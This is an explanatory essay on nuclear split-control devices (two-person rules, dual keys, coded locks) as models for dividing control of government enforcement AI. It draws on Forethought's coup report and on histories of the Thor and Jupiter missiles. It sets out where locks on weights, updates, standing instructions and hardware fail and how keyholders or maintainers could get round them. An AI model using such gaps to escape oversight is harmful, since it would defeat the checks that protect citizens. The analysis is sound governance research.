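# Two-person rules and permissive action links as models for dividing control of AI enforcement

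## What it means to split control of a weapon or an AI system

Split control is any arrangement under which no single person or office can make a dangerous system act. The best-known examples come from nuclear weapons. Since the late 1950s the United States and, to differing degrees, other nuclear-armed states have made people work on weapons in pairs, fitted the weapons with coded locks, and sent launch orders down chains in which each recipient checks that the order is genuine. Some writers on AI governance now propose similar controls for AI systems, including those a government might use to police its own population. These proposals raise the question of whether technical locks can restore some of the check that would be lost if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

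### Refusal as a check on power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the main reason the question is urgent. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report argues that even dictators depend on soldiers to carry weapons, civil servants to run offices and a workforce to produce wealth. If a ruler gives an outrageous enough order, these people may refuse openly, interpret it narrowly or tell a journalist about it. AI that did this work as well as people do would remove the dependence, because a ruler could have a replacement workforce that obeyed only him.

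The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, which Forethought in April 2025 considered far beyond the systems of the day. The main scenarios also assume that governments put such AI to work in their armies and ministries. The human check is also weaker than it may seem. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that some plotters succeeded with a few battalions because they kept the rest of the army from intervening. Rulers and plotters only ever needed enough people to act and the others to stay passive. AI would reduce the number who must act, which in the extreme case could fall to one person. That part of the argument seems sound even to someone who doubts the more dramatic scenarios built on it.

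Enforcement AI means the AI systems that a government uses to watch, police, detain, sanction or apply force. Suppose a tax authority's AI system reads every return and bank record, chooses whom to audit, and freezes accounts without a human officer's involvement. The president wants to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. An order to human auditors would have to reach several hundred people, any of whom might refuse or leak it, but one administrator can give the AI system the same order by adding a sentence to its instructions for choosing cases. The government may already have had most of the legal power to audit these people. As Forethought points out, governments often hold powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively.

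Forethought also wants developers to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but concedes that this is hard because authorities may disagree about what the law says, and a system may lack the context to judge. Trained refusal needs its own safeguard, because a president who can order the system retrained can remove the refusal.

### Where a lock could sit

A nuclear bomb has one act worth guarding, and its designers put the lock at that point. In a deployed AI system, designers could require a second party's consent for an action at five or more points, and a lock at one may do nothing to prevent misuse at another.

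The first place for a lock is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Designers could encrypt them so that nobody can load the model without the consent of several people or bodies, called keyholders. Such a lock controls whether the system runs at all. It fails completely once somebody has an unencrypted copy of the weights, because that person can run the model elsewhere.

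Permission to run a model may not include permission to change it, so training and updates need separate consideration. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new examples, could produce a model that acts against its original rules. A lock on updates would require several parties to approve each new version. If each party also keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved weights (a short code computed from the weights, which changes when they change), each can detect if someone substitutes different weights.

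A deployed AI system also has standing instructions, the persistent text or settings that tell it how to behave. Engineers often call this text a system prompt. The abuse at the hypothetical tax authority happened through these instructions, without any change to the weights, so neither of the locks just described would have caught it.

A lock on single operations would require a keyholder's consent each time the system takes a particular kind of action, such as freezing an account. This kind of lock most closely resembles nuclear controls, but it transfers least well to AI enforcement because the actions are so much more frequent. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas a tax system might freeze a thousand accounts in a morning. A keyholder who has to approve each one will either delay the work or start approving requests without reading them. The lock seems workable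 only for acts that are both rare and grave.

Finally, control could be built into the computing hardware, with chips that run only while they hold a valid licence or that halt on a remote command. This stops legitimate work along with the abuse, but it does not depend on the model behaving well, a property Forethought also wants in off-switches for autonomous weapons.

### Four devices from nuclear practice

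The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present or act together, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, the aim is only that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine in *Nuclear Operations* (2020) is stricter: both people must be certified under a programme that screens and monitors staff for reliability, know the task and the safety and security rules, and be able to spot a mistake or an improper procedure promptly. Sometimes the equipment also enforces the rule. Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to work both at once. Knowledge of the task matters because a second person who cannot follow what the first is doing cannot check it. The same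 is true of an official who signs off on an AI update that he has no means of testing. The rule is meant to catch departures from procedure, so it gives neither person a reason to stop a terrible order that arrives in proper form.

Under a dual key, two separate authorities, such as two governments, must each act before anyone can use a weapon. The United States and some of its European allies began to place missiles under such arrangements in 1958. A dual key differs from a two-person rule in who commands the key holders, though both can look the same in the control room, with two people and two keys. The members of an ordinary missile crew share a commander, who can give both of them the same order and replace either. Two governments have no common commander, so one can block a decision that the other's highest leadership has already made. A two-person crew has no authority to block such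 a decision.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters a secret number or message called the enabling code. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear and cyber command, that coded systems "separate possession from usability". Guarding or stealing a bomb does not by itself give someone a working weapon. Encrypting an AI model's weights would similarly separate possession of a stolen model from the ability to use it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) classes the PAL among measures that permit authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delaying a thief is useful if guards arrive in the meantime, but much less useful if the thief commands the guards.

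Authentication checks that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. It does not check whether the order is lawful or wise. According to the U.S. Air Force, American safety rules let commanders deviate from a particular rule in an emergency, but commanders may not expend a nuclear weapon until they receive an authentic execution order. Feaver and Geers point out that if a president has authorised a commander in advance to launch when Washington is out of reach, that commander needs the means to issue a valid order. The commander can therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. At the tax authority, a perfect authentication system would confirm that the instruction to audit opposition donors came from the president's office and then let it through.

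### The always/never problem

All four devices can hinder legitimate use, and this problem has shaped nuclear command from the start. Narang (2020), writing on the command systems of regional nuclear powers, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming it the always/never problem, the demand that a weapon always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. The U.S. Air Force describes a similar "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, yet neither a single person nor a mechanical fault may set one off.

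Measures that serve one goal often harm the other. The clearest case is pre-delegation, the practice of authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower did this in May 1957 for emergencies that left no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers report that between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch. Pre-delegation served the "always" goal, because a surprise attack that killed the president would otherwise have left no one to order the arsenal's use. But it works only if nothing can physically stop the commander from launching, so he must either already have the enabling codes or have weapons without coded locks. The country then relies on his integrity to prevent unauthorised use, the "never" goal. Feaver and Geers add a third goal, much tighter civilian control than ordinary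 weapons receive, and call the three a trilemma.

Feaver also distinguished assertive from delegative control, a contrast scholars still use to classify national systems. Under assertive control, political leaders centralise both the decision to use nuclear weapons and physical custody of them. This favours "never", but it slows the response and makes the system more vulnerable to an attack on the leadership. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold the weapons and have some freedom to decide whether to use them, which favours "always" but raises the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

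In *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), Narang objects to the two-way sorting. He argues that every state delegates at some point, in the sense that it gives the people who will fire the weapons the ability to use them, whether or not it also gives them the authority. A state may control its weapons tightly in peacetime and loosen that control as a crisis grows, and it may treat one part of its force differently from another. Judging a lock therefore requires asking about its condition in a severe crisis as well as in peacetime. This also matters for AI, because Forethought expects leaders to deploy obedient systems with the least scrutiny during emergencies.

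Enforcement AI may not face the always/never problem in its full severity. Feaver and Geers doubt that the dilemma applies to cyber weapons as it does to nuclear ones, because cyber weapons pose no immediate apocalyptic threat, and similar reasoning seems to hold for much of enforcement AI's work. If the tax system stops for a week, the treasury collects some money late, whereas a state whose nuclear force cannot respond may be destroyed. A government could therefore accept stricter safeguards against unauthorized use in its enforcement systems than in its missiles, even if those safeguards sometimes block authorized use. The exceptions are systems where a stoppage can kill people, such as one that dispatches police to emergencies, and governments would face strong pressure to build a bypass into them.

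### Dividing authority and enforcing it

Assertive and delegative control differ over how far down a chain of command the power to act should go, but both have a single authority at the top. In the United States, that authority is the president. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* stresses that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. American crews and coded locks prevent people below the president from using a weapon without his authorization, but they don't give anyone a veto over him.

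"Split control" can mean either dividing authority between independent bodies, each of which can stop the other, or enforcing a single superior's authority over subordinates. A separation of powers needs the first kind, but most of the nuclear record concerns the second.

The same two-person lock can protect a ruler or constrain one, depending on whether the ruler controls the people who hold the codes. Suppose that a system accepts a command only when two officials each enter half of a code. If the president appoints both and can dismiss whichever one refuses, the lock protects the president against disobedient staff. If a court whose judges the president cannot dismiss holds one half, the court can block the president, even though the mechanism is the same. Two-party approval could therefore limit how a government uses enforcement AI, but it could also strengthen the government's control.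 A government could install it on its policing system and truthfully describe it as two-person control, while protecting itself only against a reluctant administrator who might have switched the system off. The ruler would then be less constrained than with no lock at all.

Separate institutions can still be under one person's control. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, an American reference work, recounts that Congress wanted civilian control over nuclear energy after the Second World War and so created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, with a Military Liaison Committee to handle business between the commission and the armed forces. The commission's successor, the National Nuclear Security Administration, is also outside the Defense Department, but both belong to the executive branch and answer to the same president.

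### Five questions to ask of any lock

A lock can divide power or concentrate it, depending on details that its technical description tends to leave out. Five questions cover most of these details.

1. What does the lock cover? At the tax authority, a lock on the weights would have left the standing instructions open to anyone with an administrator's password. The answer should name the specific act that nobody can perform alone.

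2. Who holds the keys? The number matters, and so does the rule for combining them, such as a threshold under which any three of five keyholders can act. Independence matters at least as much. Five keyholders who belong to one party or rely on one piece of software are open to common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Keyholders can also become the danger. Forethought considers having AI systems defer wholly to a committee that interprets their rules, and observes that the committee could then stage a coup itself.

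3. Who appoints the keyholders, and who can remove them? A veto is worth little if the person it restrains can dismiss its holder that afternoon and install someone more agreeable. The speed of removal counts here, as does whether the key still works while a dispute over the dismissal goes on.

4. What happens when consent is missing? This is the default state of the system: it can stop, continue, or fall back to limited operation. A PAL without its code leaves the weapon unarmed, which is plainly the right default for a bomb. An enforcement system runs all day, and the choice is harder. If it carries on as before, a keyholder can veto a new instruction but can do nothing about a bad one already in force. If it stops, each keyholder whose consent is indispensable gains the power to halt tax collection, and may be tempted to bargain with it. Limited operation might mean that the system goes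 on processing ordinary returns and freezes no accounts.

5. Who maintains the lock? Somebody has to repair it, replace its codes and install new versions, and a person who can do those things may be able to get round it. According to the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the civilian nuclear agency, designs and certifies the components that arm and fire American weapons, so the services that would use the weapons do not build these parts themselves. Software makes the problem worse. Altering a lock inside a warhead takes physical access to the warhead, whereas a supplier that sends updates to a tax authority's AI system could remove an approval step from every copy overnight, and that supplier may appear on nobody's list of keyholders.

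## Dual keys between governments: American weapons in Europe, 1958 to 1962

The dual key is the nuclear arrangement that looks most like a separation of powers. The United States agreed to place missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey under dual keys, and it put bombs on allied aircraft under a looser version. American officers kept custody of the warheads, while the allies supplied the crews, the pilots and most of the guards. Each government's actual control varied a good deal from one weapon to another.

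### Thor: two governments, two keys

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs its control arrangements from archives and the recollections of Royal Air Force (RAF) officers. The American and British governments signed their agreement on 22 February 1958, after eighteen months of negotiation. Six days earlier, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had proposed the wording that made launching "a matter for joint decision by the two governments".

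The agreement brought 60 missiles to Britain, three at each of four main bases and sixteen satellite stations. The RAF made each site a squadron and manned it with RAF personnel. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, American proposals to man the sites with US servicemen had run into political pressure in Britain, and the warheads stayed under American control because of the McMahon Act, the American law on atomic energy.

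Launch orders came down two separate channels. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through the 7th Air Division to the squadrons, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. A former RAF launch control officer described the fifteen-minute countdown to Twigge and Scott in five phases:

1. The crew checked the equipment and targeting data and started the countdown.
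2. They drew back the shelter, raised the missile and entered the target.
3. They loaded the fuel and rechecked the target data and valves.
4. They switched the missile to its own power and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. They received authenticated launch codes, the officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. On this account, both keys were used at the very end, so "launch sequence" must mean the final firing steps. An RAF crew could raise and fuel a missile before either key was needed.

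At first the planners meant to store the warheads away from the missiles and fit them only in a crisis. The distance would have protected American custody but made Thor slow. The force needed 57 hours to get ready with the warheads in central storage at Lakenheath, 24 hours with them at the main bases, and fifteen minutes with them already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and the decision to fit the warheads came in May 1960. That month Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, received a sharp objection to the plan. The objection was that if possession of one firing key amounted to exclusive American custody, the ally who held the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

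The American key was also less secure than it looked. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in every missile. Another RAF officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently in order to improve it. Both accounts come from letters the officers wrote to Twigge and Scott long afterwards, but British defence papers of September 1962 support the general point, recording that a particular combination of accidents could at one time have launched many American missiles simultaneously.

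Twigge and Scott conclude that the British veto was stronger than the American one. They think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles without American consent. But they find it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because everyone at the launch controls was British except for one American. They found no suggestion that any RAF crew considered a seizure.

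The British and American keys controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, brought 59 of the 60 Thor missiles to fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The American 7th Air Division almost certainly noticed, but its keys could not stop him from readying the missiles.

### The 1960 inspection and the lone sentry

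On the continent the United States relied more on people than on hardware. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw nuclear weapons, sent five members to inspect the arrangements in November and December 1960. They visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In a letter to President Kennedy the following February, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the custody system "fictional". It warned him about the risks of unauthorised use and accidental detonation, and in particular about the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey.

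In the best-known scene from this inspection, an allied aircraft loaded with fully operational nuclear weapons stood on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off at the first warning. The only visible sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

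The story is second-hand, and the scholars who passed it on admitted that the details were hazy. They placed such scenes in both Germany and Turkey, and were unsure whether the aircraft was German or Turkish. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not mention the sentry in its letter to Kennedy. A 1962 letter from the committee does confirm that Agnew and John Foster were the consultants it had asked in 1960 to look into coded locks. The committee was not a neutral witness either. It had been fighting the executive branch over custody for some time, and State Department staff remarked that its members had found what many of them hoped to find.

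A State Department observer who joined a survey of allied bases in April 1962 gave a more detailed account in a secret report, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a German air base, he saw an alert area with armed aircraft ready to leave within fifteen minutes. One American custodian with a pistol stood beside each aircraft, and a German guard with a machine pistol stood almost next to him. The American could use his weapon only to defend his own life or when the German air force asked him to. German personnel decided who entered the area, and the American visitors could get in only because permission from the German chain of command had arrived the day before.

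The base also had a two-person rule, under which nobody could go alone into the circle painted around each aircraft. The rule's designers had intended two Americans to watch each other there. By 1962 a German guard was watching the American custodian, even though the United States was supposed to have custody of the bomb. This arrangement could still catch a careless or disturbed individual, but it did not protect the United States if the German side as a whole decided to use the bomb. Once an aircraft was on the alert pad, the only step left was the pilot's final arming of the bomb in the air.

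The observer concluded that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to weapons already attached to aircraft or missiles, and that the United States had no effective overall plan to prevent it. He noted that the State and Defense Departments had defended the programme's legality in August 1961 partly by arguing that American personnel controlled access to the weapons. However, American personnel did not control access at the air force sites he visited.

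His report supports the substance of the sentry story, though it cannot confirm the conversation. The story is also consistent with an earlier review of nuclear command, which General Earle Partridge's task force conducted during the Berlin crisis of 1961. According to the National Security Archive commentary reprinted as OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), the task force found the safeguards on American-controlled weapons adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces.

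Army weapons were under firmer American control. American soldiers kept the nuclear warheads for rockets and howitzers in storage areas that only Americans controlled, and the guards had orders to use their weapons to prevent unauthorised access. The alliance was the same, so the difference seems to have come mainly from readiness. A German aircraft that had to leave within fifteen minutes needed its bomb already on board, so the bomb could not be kept in an area closed to Germans.

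The official description left all of this out. In September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the White House a set of briefings. In *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962), he assured the White House that nobody could use an American weapon until the president authorised it, and that "administrative and physical safeguards" guaranteed this.

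### The Jupiters and the order to destroy them

Jupiter was a missile of the same class as Thor. By 1962 the United States had placed 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey, under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. The missiles stood upright in threes with their warheads attached. At each site an American launch authentication officer sat in the control van and wore three keys, one for each missile. Nobody was supposed to be able to fuel a missile or finish preparing it without the officer's key, so the American veto came earlier in the countdown than with Thor. A separate firing key lay in a safe, and its holder was to take it out only when an authenticated order arrived from NATO headquarters.

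Usually a single American air policeman patrolled outside the van to watch the warheads, while the host country's guards controlled the gate and protected the missiles. The policeman too could use his gun only to protect himself. Americans could not reach the warheads without help, because the host country's personnel operated the equipment that lowered the missiles to the ground. The State Department observer therefore called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". He thought that if anyone removed the American officer, a determined crew could eventually reach the electrical circuit and launch.

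He judged the security system well designed to stop unauthorised use, except after a deliberate national decision or during an internal revolt. Rebels who seized the missiles would probably have found them useless in a civil conflict, because a special American staff at NATO headquarters calculated the targeting and nobody on the spot would have known how to aim at anything local. Allied aircraft had no such safeguard, because a pilot could fly to a different target.

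The Cuban crisis made the Jupiter missiles in Turkey an urgent problem. The Soviet Union might have attacked them in reply to an American strike on Cuba, and a local crew might then have fired them. Twigge and Scott report that the risk of unauthorised use greatly worried senior American officials, including Kennedy. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

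The survey of the previous April suggests that the Americans on the spot could have stopped a launch but could not have secured the warheads. A rifle shot through a missile's thin skin would have released its fuel, and a grenade could have wrecked the equipment in the launch van. Either act would have taken moments. Even with new equipment and extra trained staff, destroying the warheads would have taken an hour and a half, and flying them out about a day. With the equipment available in April, flying them out would have taken forty-five hours. The order thus depended on a few Americans being alive, armed and willing to sabotage an ally's missiles while surrounded by that ally's troops. Nobody had to carry it out, but a president with full confidence in the authentication officer's key would have had less reason to give it.

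The British government knew very little about this. On 28 October, the day the crisis ended, Macmillan's private secretary wrote to the White House to ask which missiles in Turkey were operational and whether Turks or Americans manned them.

### A veto or a promise

Britain had a real veto over Thor because its own officers held the key and ran the site. The United States could not have launched the missiles without storming an RAF station. A physical mechanism enforced the American veto over Thor in normal conditions, but that veto would have been weaker against a British government determined to break the agreement. At the Jupiter sites and on the German aircraft, the American veto was closer to a promise by the host government. It could delay a crew or expose a rogue pilot but not stop a national army.

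Force was the obvious way to get past a lone custodian, but allied crews' daily work beside the weapons created a subtler risk. They serviced the surrounding equipment and had time to learn its weaknesses, as the RAF officers' "game" shows. Each step towards faster readiness brought the crews closer to the weapons.

Political pressure could also weaken a veto, even with the locks intact. On 27 October 1962 Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that Kennedy had promised to tell Macmillan before taking drastic action, but not to consult him. If Macmillan asked for more time, Caccia warned, Kennedy would conclude that Britain had wanted to "chicken out", and relations would suffer lasting damage. Caccia was writing about diplomacy, not the Thor keys, but the same fear would surely have weighed on a minister whom Washington asked to agree to a launch. Macmillan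 considered offering to immobilise the Thors as part of a settlement, but he put the idea to Kennedy first and dropped it when Kennedy showed no enthusiasm.

The British veto was also narrow. Britain could keep the Thors out of a war, but it had no comparable means of staying out of the war itself. The veto covered 60 missiles at a time when the United States had an estimated 5,000 warheads able to reach the Soviet Union. The two governments had only an understanding that they would decide jointly on the use of American bombers based in Britain. The June 1958 version of this understanding was not binding and made the decision depend on "the circumstances at the time", according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog.

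The arrangement achieved much of what its makers wanted politically. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government over its lack of control of American nuclear operations, and during the negotiations British ministers asked for a clause "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The RAF's key gave them more than the appearance of control. Allies gained a part in nuclear defence, while the United States could maintain that it had not handed over its weapons. The presence of an American custodian, however weak, also meant that an ally would have to overpower or deceive an American to take a weapon, which no government could do gradually or through a misunderstanding. The 1958 definition of custody that the State Department observer cited required little more: that taking a weapon without authority should require "an act of force".

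The charge that American custody was a fiction applies most strongly to what Washington told the Soviet Union and Congress. American officials had told the Soviet Union that their custody of the Jupiters was "exclusive", a claim the State Department observer found difficult to justify. Congress had received assurances that custody of the weapons would remain separate from the missiles and aircraft that carried them, which stopped being true once the warheads were attached. Such a fiction can hold an alliance together for years in peacetime, but in a crisis it can give a president false confidence about who can launch which weapons.

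Kennedy's decisions in 1962 suggest that he accepted both parts of this judgement. The record of a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that he resumed sending nuclear weapons to allied forces that spring. In June he ordered coded locks for the weapons assigned to NATO.

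## Permissive action links: coded locks on nuclear weapons

Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160, is accompanied by a memorandum that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him eight days earlier. Kennedy had asked Wiesner how quickly the government could put coded locks on its nuclear weapons overseas, and how much money the Atomic Energy Commission would need. Wiesner gave him dates and prices, but also pointed out that the right choice depended on what the president wanted the locks to prevent.

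### Four purposes for a lock

Wiesner listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. protecting weapons against a single disturbed individual (his word was "psychotic");
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. keeping control when American or allied forces might use the weapons without authority, in a period of high tension or in actual fighting;
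4. making sure that nobody could use a weapon that an organised group or a foreign power had seized by force.

He thought the first was achievable. Existing precautions already met it in part, and he expected the new locks to give "probably decisive" further protection. He was nearly as confident about the third, but claimed only that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons, not that they would prevent it. A crew without the code would have to do something slow and conspicuous before it could fire, which would give its superiors time to react.

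Wiesner wrote in 1962 that nobody could fully achieve the fourth objective without further development, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to get round the lock. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had already warned about American weapons in Turkey late in 1960, after that year's military coup. The staff feared that the leaders of an army coup might seize one or more "inadequately protected weapons". They also claimed that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country during the 1960 coup. Norstad denied it and said that officers had only made a routine check that the evacuation plans were up to date.

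Wiesner left the second objective outside his review, although the committee's inspectors had complained in 1960 that American custody was a legal fiction. No engineer could have settled the issue. It is up to lawyers and Congress to decide whether the United States has custody of a bomb on a German aircraft because an American knows a code that the German pilot does not.

### Five options and their cost

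The Atomic Energy Commission recommended two kinds of equipment for a crash programme. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so technicians would fit them with a mechanical combination lock until something better was ready. For those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, custodians would keep a separate part needed for arming in a safe designed to destroy its contents.

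Wiesner set out five programmes, from the narrowest to the widest. The White House estimates were as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Weapons covered | Planned completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert (four aircraft per squadron) | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
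| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, with the British ones included | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those on American aircraft and missiles in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
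| V | Option IV, plus American weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. Option III would have locked every weapon assigned to an ally for $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million, more than half the total, went on weapons held by American forces. Kennedy therefore spent more on controlling his own services than on controlling allies, although the coded lock is often described as a device for controlling allies and the pressure for it did begin there. Universal locks may also have been easier to explain abroad, since locking only allied weapons would have singled out the allies as untrustworthy. Kennedy told his defence secretary to consult the secretary of state about the political problems before settling the order of installation.

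Wiesner called the cost relatively small and concluded that the president could decide on policy grounds alone. Option V did not cover every weapon. The programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, because of its size and because troops might take it far forward. Those troops would be the hardest for a headquarters to supervise in combat, so Wiesner's third objective mattered a good deal for this weapon. The order also covered only weapons assigned to NATO commands, which left out the bombers and long-range missiles based in the United States.

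The Jupiter missiles were the top priority for coded locks, but this made little difference. The United States withdrew the missiles in 1963, and even the quickest option would not have finished locking their warheads until that year.

### From combination locks to multi-code devices

Kennedy also ordered urgent research on better locks. Wiesner had recommended building an electronic version into every future weapon so that the option of a lock would always exist. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from two unofficial accounts. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs who had never held a security clearance, gathered declassified papers and published histories. He ended his talk on them, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), by admitting that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. *US Nuclear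 Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the successive models in more detail but draws partly on Bellovin, so agreement between the two accounts is not independent confirmation.

The first locks were mechanical combination locks, and anyone who had the weapon could try as many combinations as he liked. The first electromechanical model, Category A (usually written CAT A), followed in the early 1960s. It had a four-digit code that the crew entered through a portable device, and it too allowed unlimited attempts. Elliott explains that the designers assumed the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands, where colleagues would soon notice a rogue officer trying codes. They had designed for Wiesner's first objective and had not planned for a thief with time and privacy.

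Commanders could divide a code between two people, so that each knew half and neither could unlock the weapon alone. This practice, known as split knowledge, enforces the two-person rule without relying on a guard, who may look away or follow an officer's instructions to leave. It offers no protection against a commander who can order both people to recite their halves.

CAT B and CAT C locks took codes of up to six digits and limited the number of attempts. The limit adds more security than the extra digits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so someone allowed, for example, ten guesses has a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. Bellovin reports that a weapon will permanently disable itself after too many wrong codes. This would happen whether a thief was guessing or a frightened crew had misread a genuine message. Allowing fewer errors therefore makes misuse less likely but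 accidental loss of the weapon more likely, which is a small-scale example of the always/never problem.

CAT B also allowed aircrews to unlock a bomb from the cockpit, so the code could stay locked away on the ground until the aircraft was in the air. Not every aircraft had the necessary equipment. On the B-1 bomber, according to Elliott, ground crews had to open the lock before take-off, and a second coded switch then stopped the aircrew from releasing the bomb. Without that switch, headquarters would have given up its technical control while the aircraft was still on the runway.

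The later CAT D and CAT F models, which Elliott dates to the 1980s, accept several codes with different effects. One code may open a particular group of weapons and leave the rest locked, so a president could release the bombs for one region or operation without releasing the whole stockpile. Training codes make the weapon respond as if a crew had armed it, while it stays safe, so crews can rehearse without learning a live code. Other codes disarm the weapon, test the lock or replace the existing code. Replacing the code, or rekeying, is important because officers who learned it during an alert still know it afterward, and only a new code makes that knowledge useless.

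These models also went a long way towards meeting Wiesner's fourth objective. The lock is deep inside the weapon under a protective skin, and tampering with the skin may disable or destroy the weapon. A commander can also disable the weapon deliberately. According to Elliott, American bombs for fighter aircraft had CAT F locks around 2005, while those for the long-range B-2 had the older CAT D. This seems to fit the locks' origins, since bombs for fighters are the most likely to be kept at allied airfields. Elliott could not establish what locks, if any, the warheads of the land-based and submarine missiles had.

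Bellovin thought the newest lock was apparently impossible to bypass, but added that he really hoped the locks worked as advertised. This uncertainty is tolerable for a nuclear weapon because the government that relies on the lock employs the people who can test it. A lock on enforcement AI would be harder to vouch for. If it is meant to restrain the government, the courts, the legislature and the public need their own reasons to believe it works, and an assurance from the government's engineers would not be enough.

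### Who holds the code

The most important point in Wiesner's memorandum is that the numbers that opened the locks could be held "at any echelon of command". If circumstances required, the American custodian beside the weapon could hold them, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as if it had no lock. Wiesner repeated the point on the next page, saying that he wished to emphasise it.

He was answering the fear that locks would slow the forces down, and his argument is good reassurance. It also means that the degree of central control depends on who holds the code, not just on the lock. If the code for a bomb under an aircraft in Germany is in Washington, nobody in Europe can arm the bomb until a message arrives, and the message may never come if Washington is destroyed first. If NATO's supreme commander holds the code, a general in Europe has the power to release the bomb, regardless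 of the president's legal authority. If the custodian carries the code, the bomb's security depends on one young American, as it did before, except that he now guards the code as well as the aircraft. The lock is the same in all three cases, so an inspector could not tell them apart by examining the weapon.

How far the lock centralises control depends on who holds the code, and the government can change the holder in a few minutes without touching the weapon. Wiesner called the arrangements this requires "a communication and management problem", which could be very simple or very complex. In the simple version, a headquarters sends the code number by the same route as the order to fire. In more complex ones, it encodes the number or gives different weapons different numbers. According to Elliott, if a single level of command holds all the codes, its destruction or a broken communications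 link could leave the whole stockpile useless, but the further down the codes go, the greater the chance that someone will reveal or misuse them. The extreme case would be a code that everyone knows, as in the disputed story that Strategic Air Command set its Minuteman codes to eight zeros.

American practice seems to fall between keeping the codes in a single vault in Washington and giving each base an open list. Bellovin found that the codes were fairly widely distributed in encrypted form, including at air force bases. A base could therefore keep a code in its safe but need something from higher command to read it. This arrangement withstands the loss of some communications better than a single vault would, and it gives the base less freedom than an open list.

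People often confuse these enabling codes with the authentication codes that the president carries. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the authority to use nuclear weapons in most nuclear-armed countries is held much higher in the chain of command than the physical ability to use them. A coded lock moves that ability up the chain, but only to the level where the code is held.

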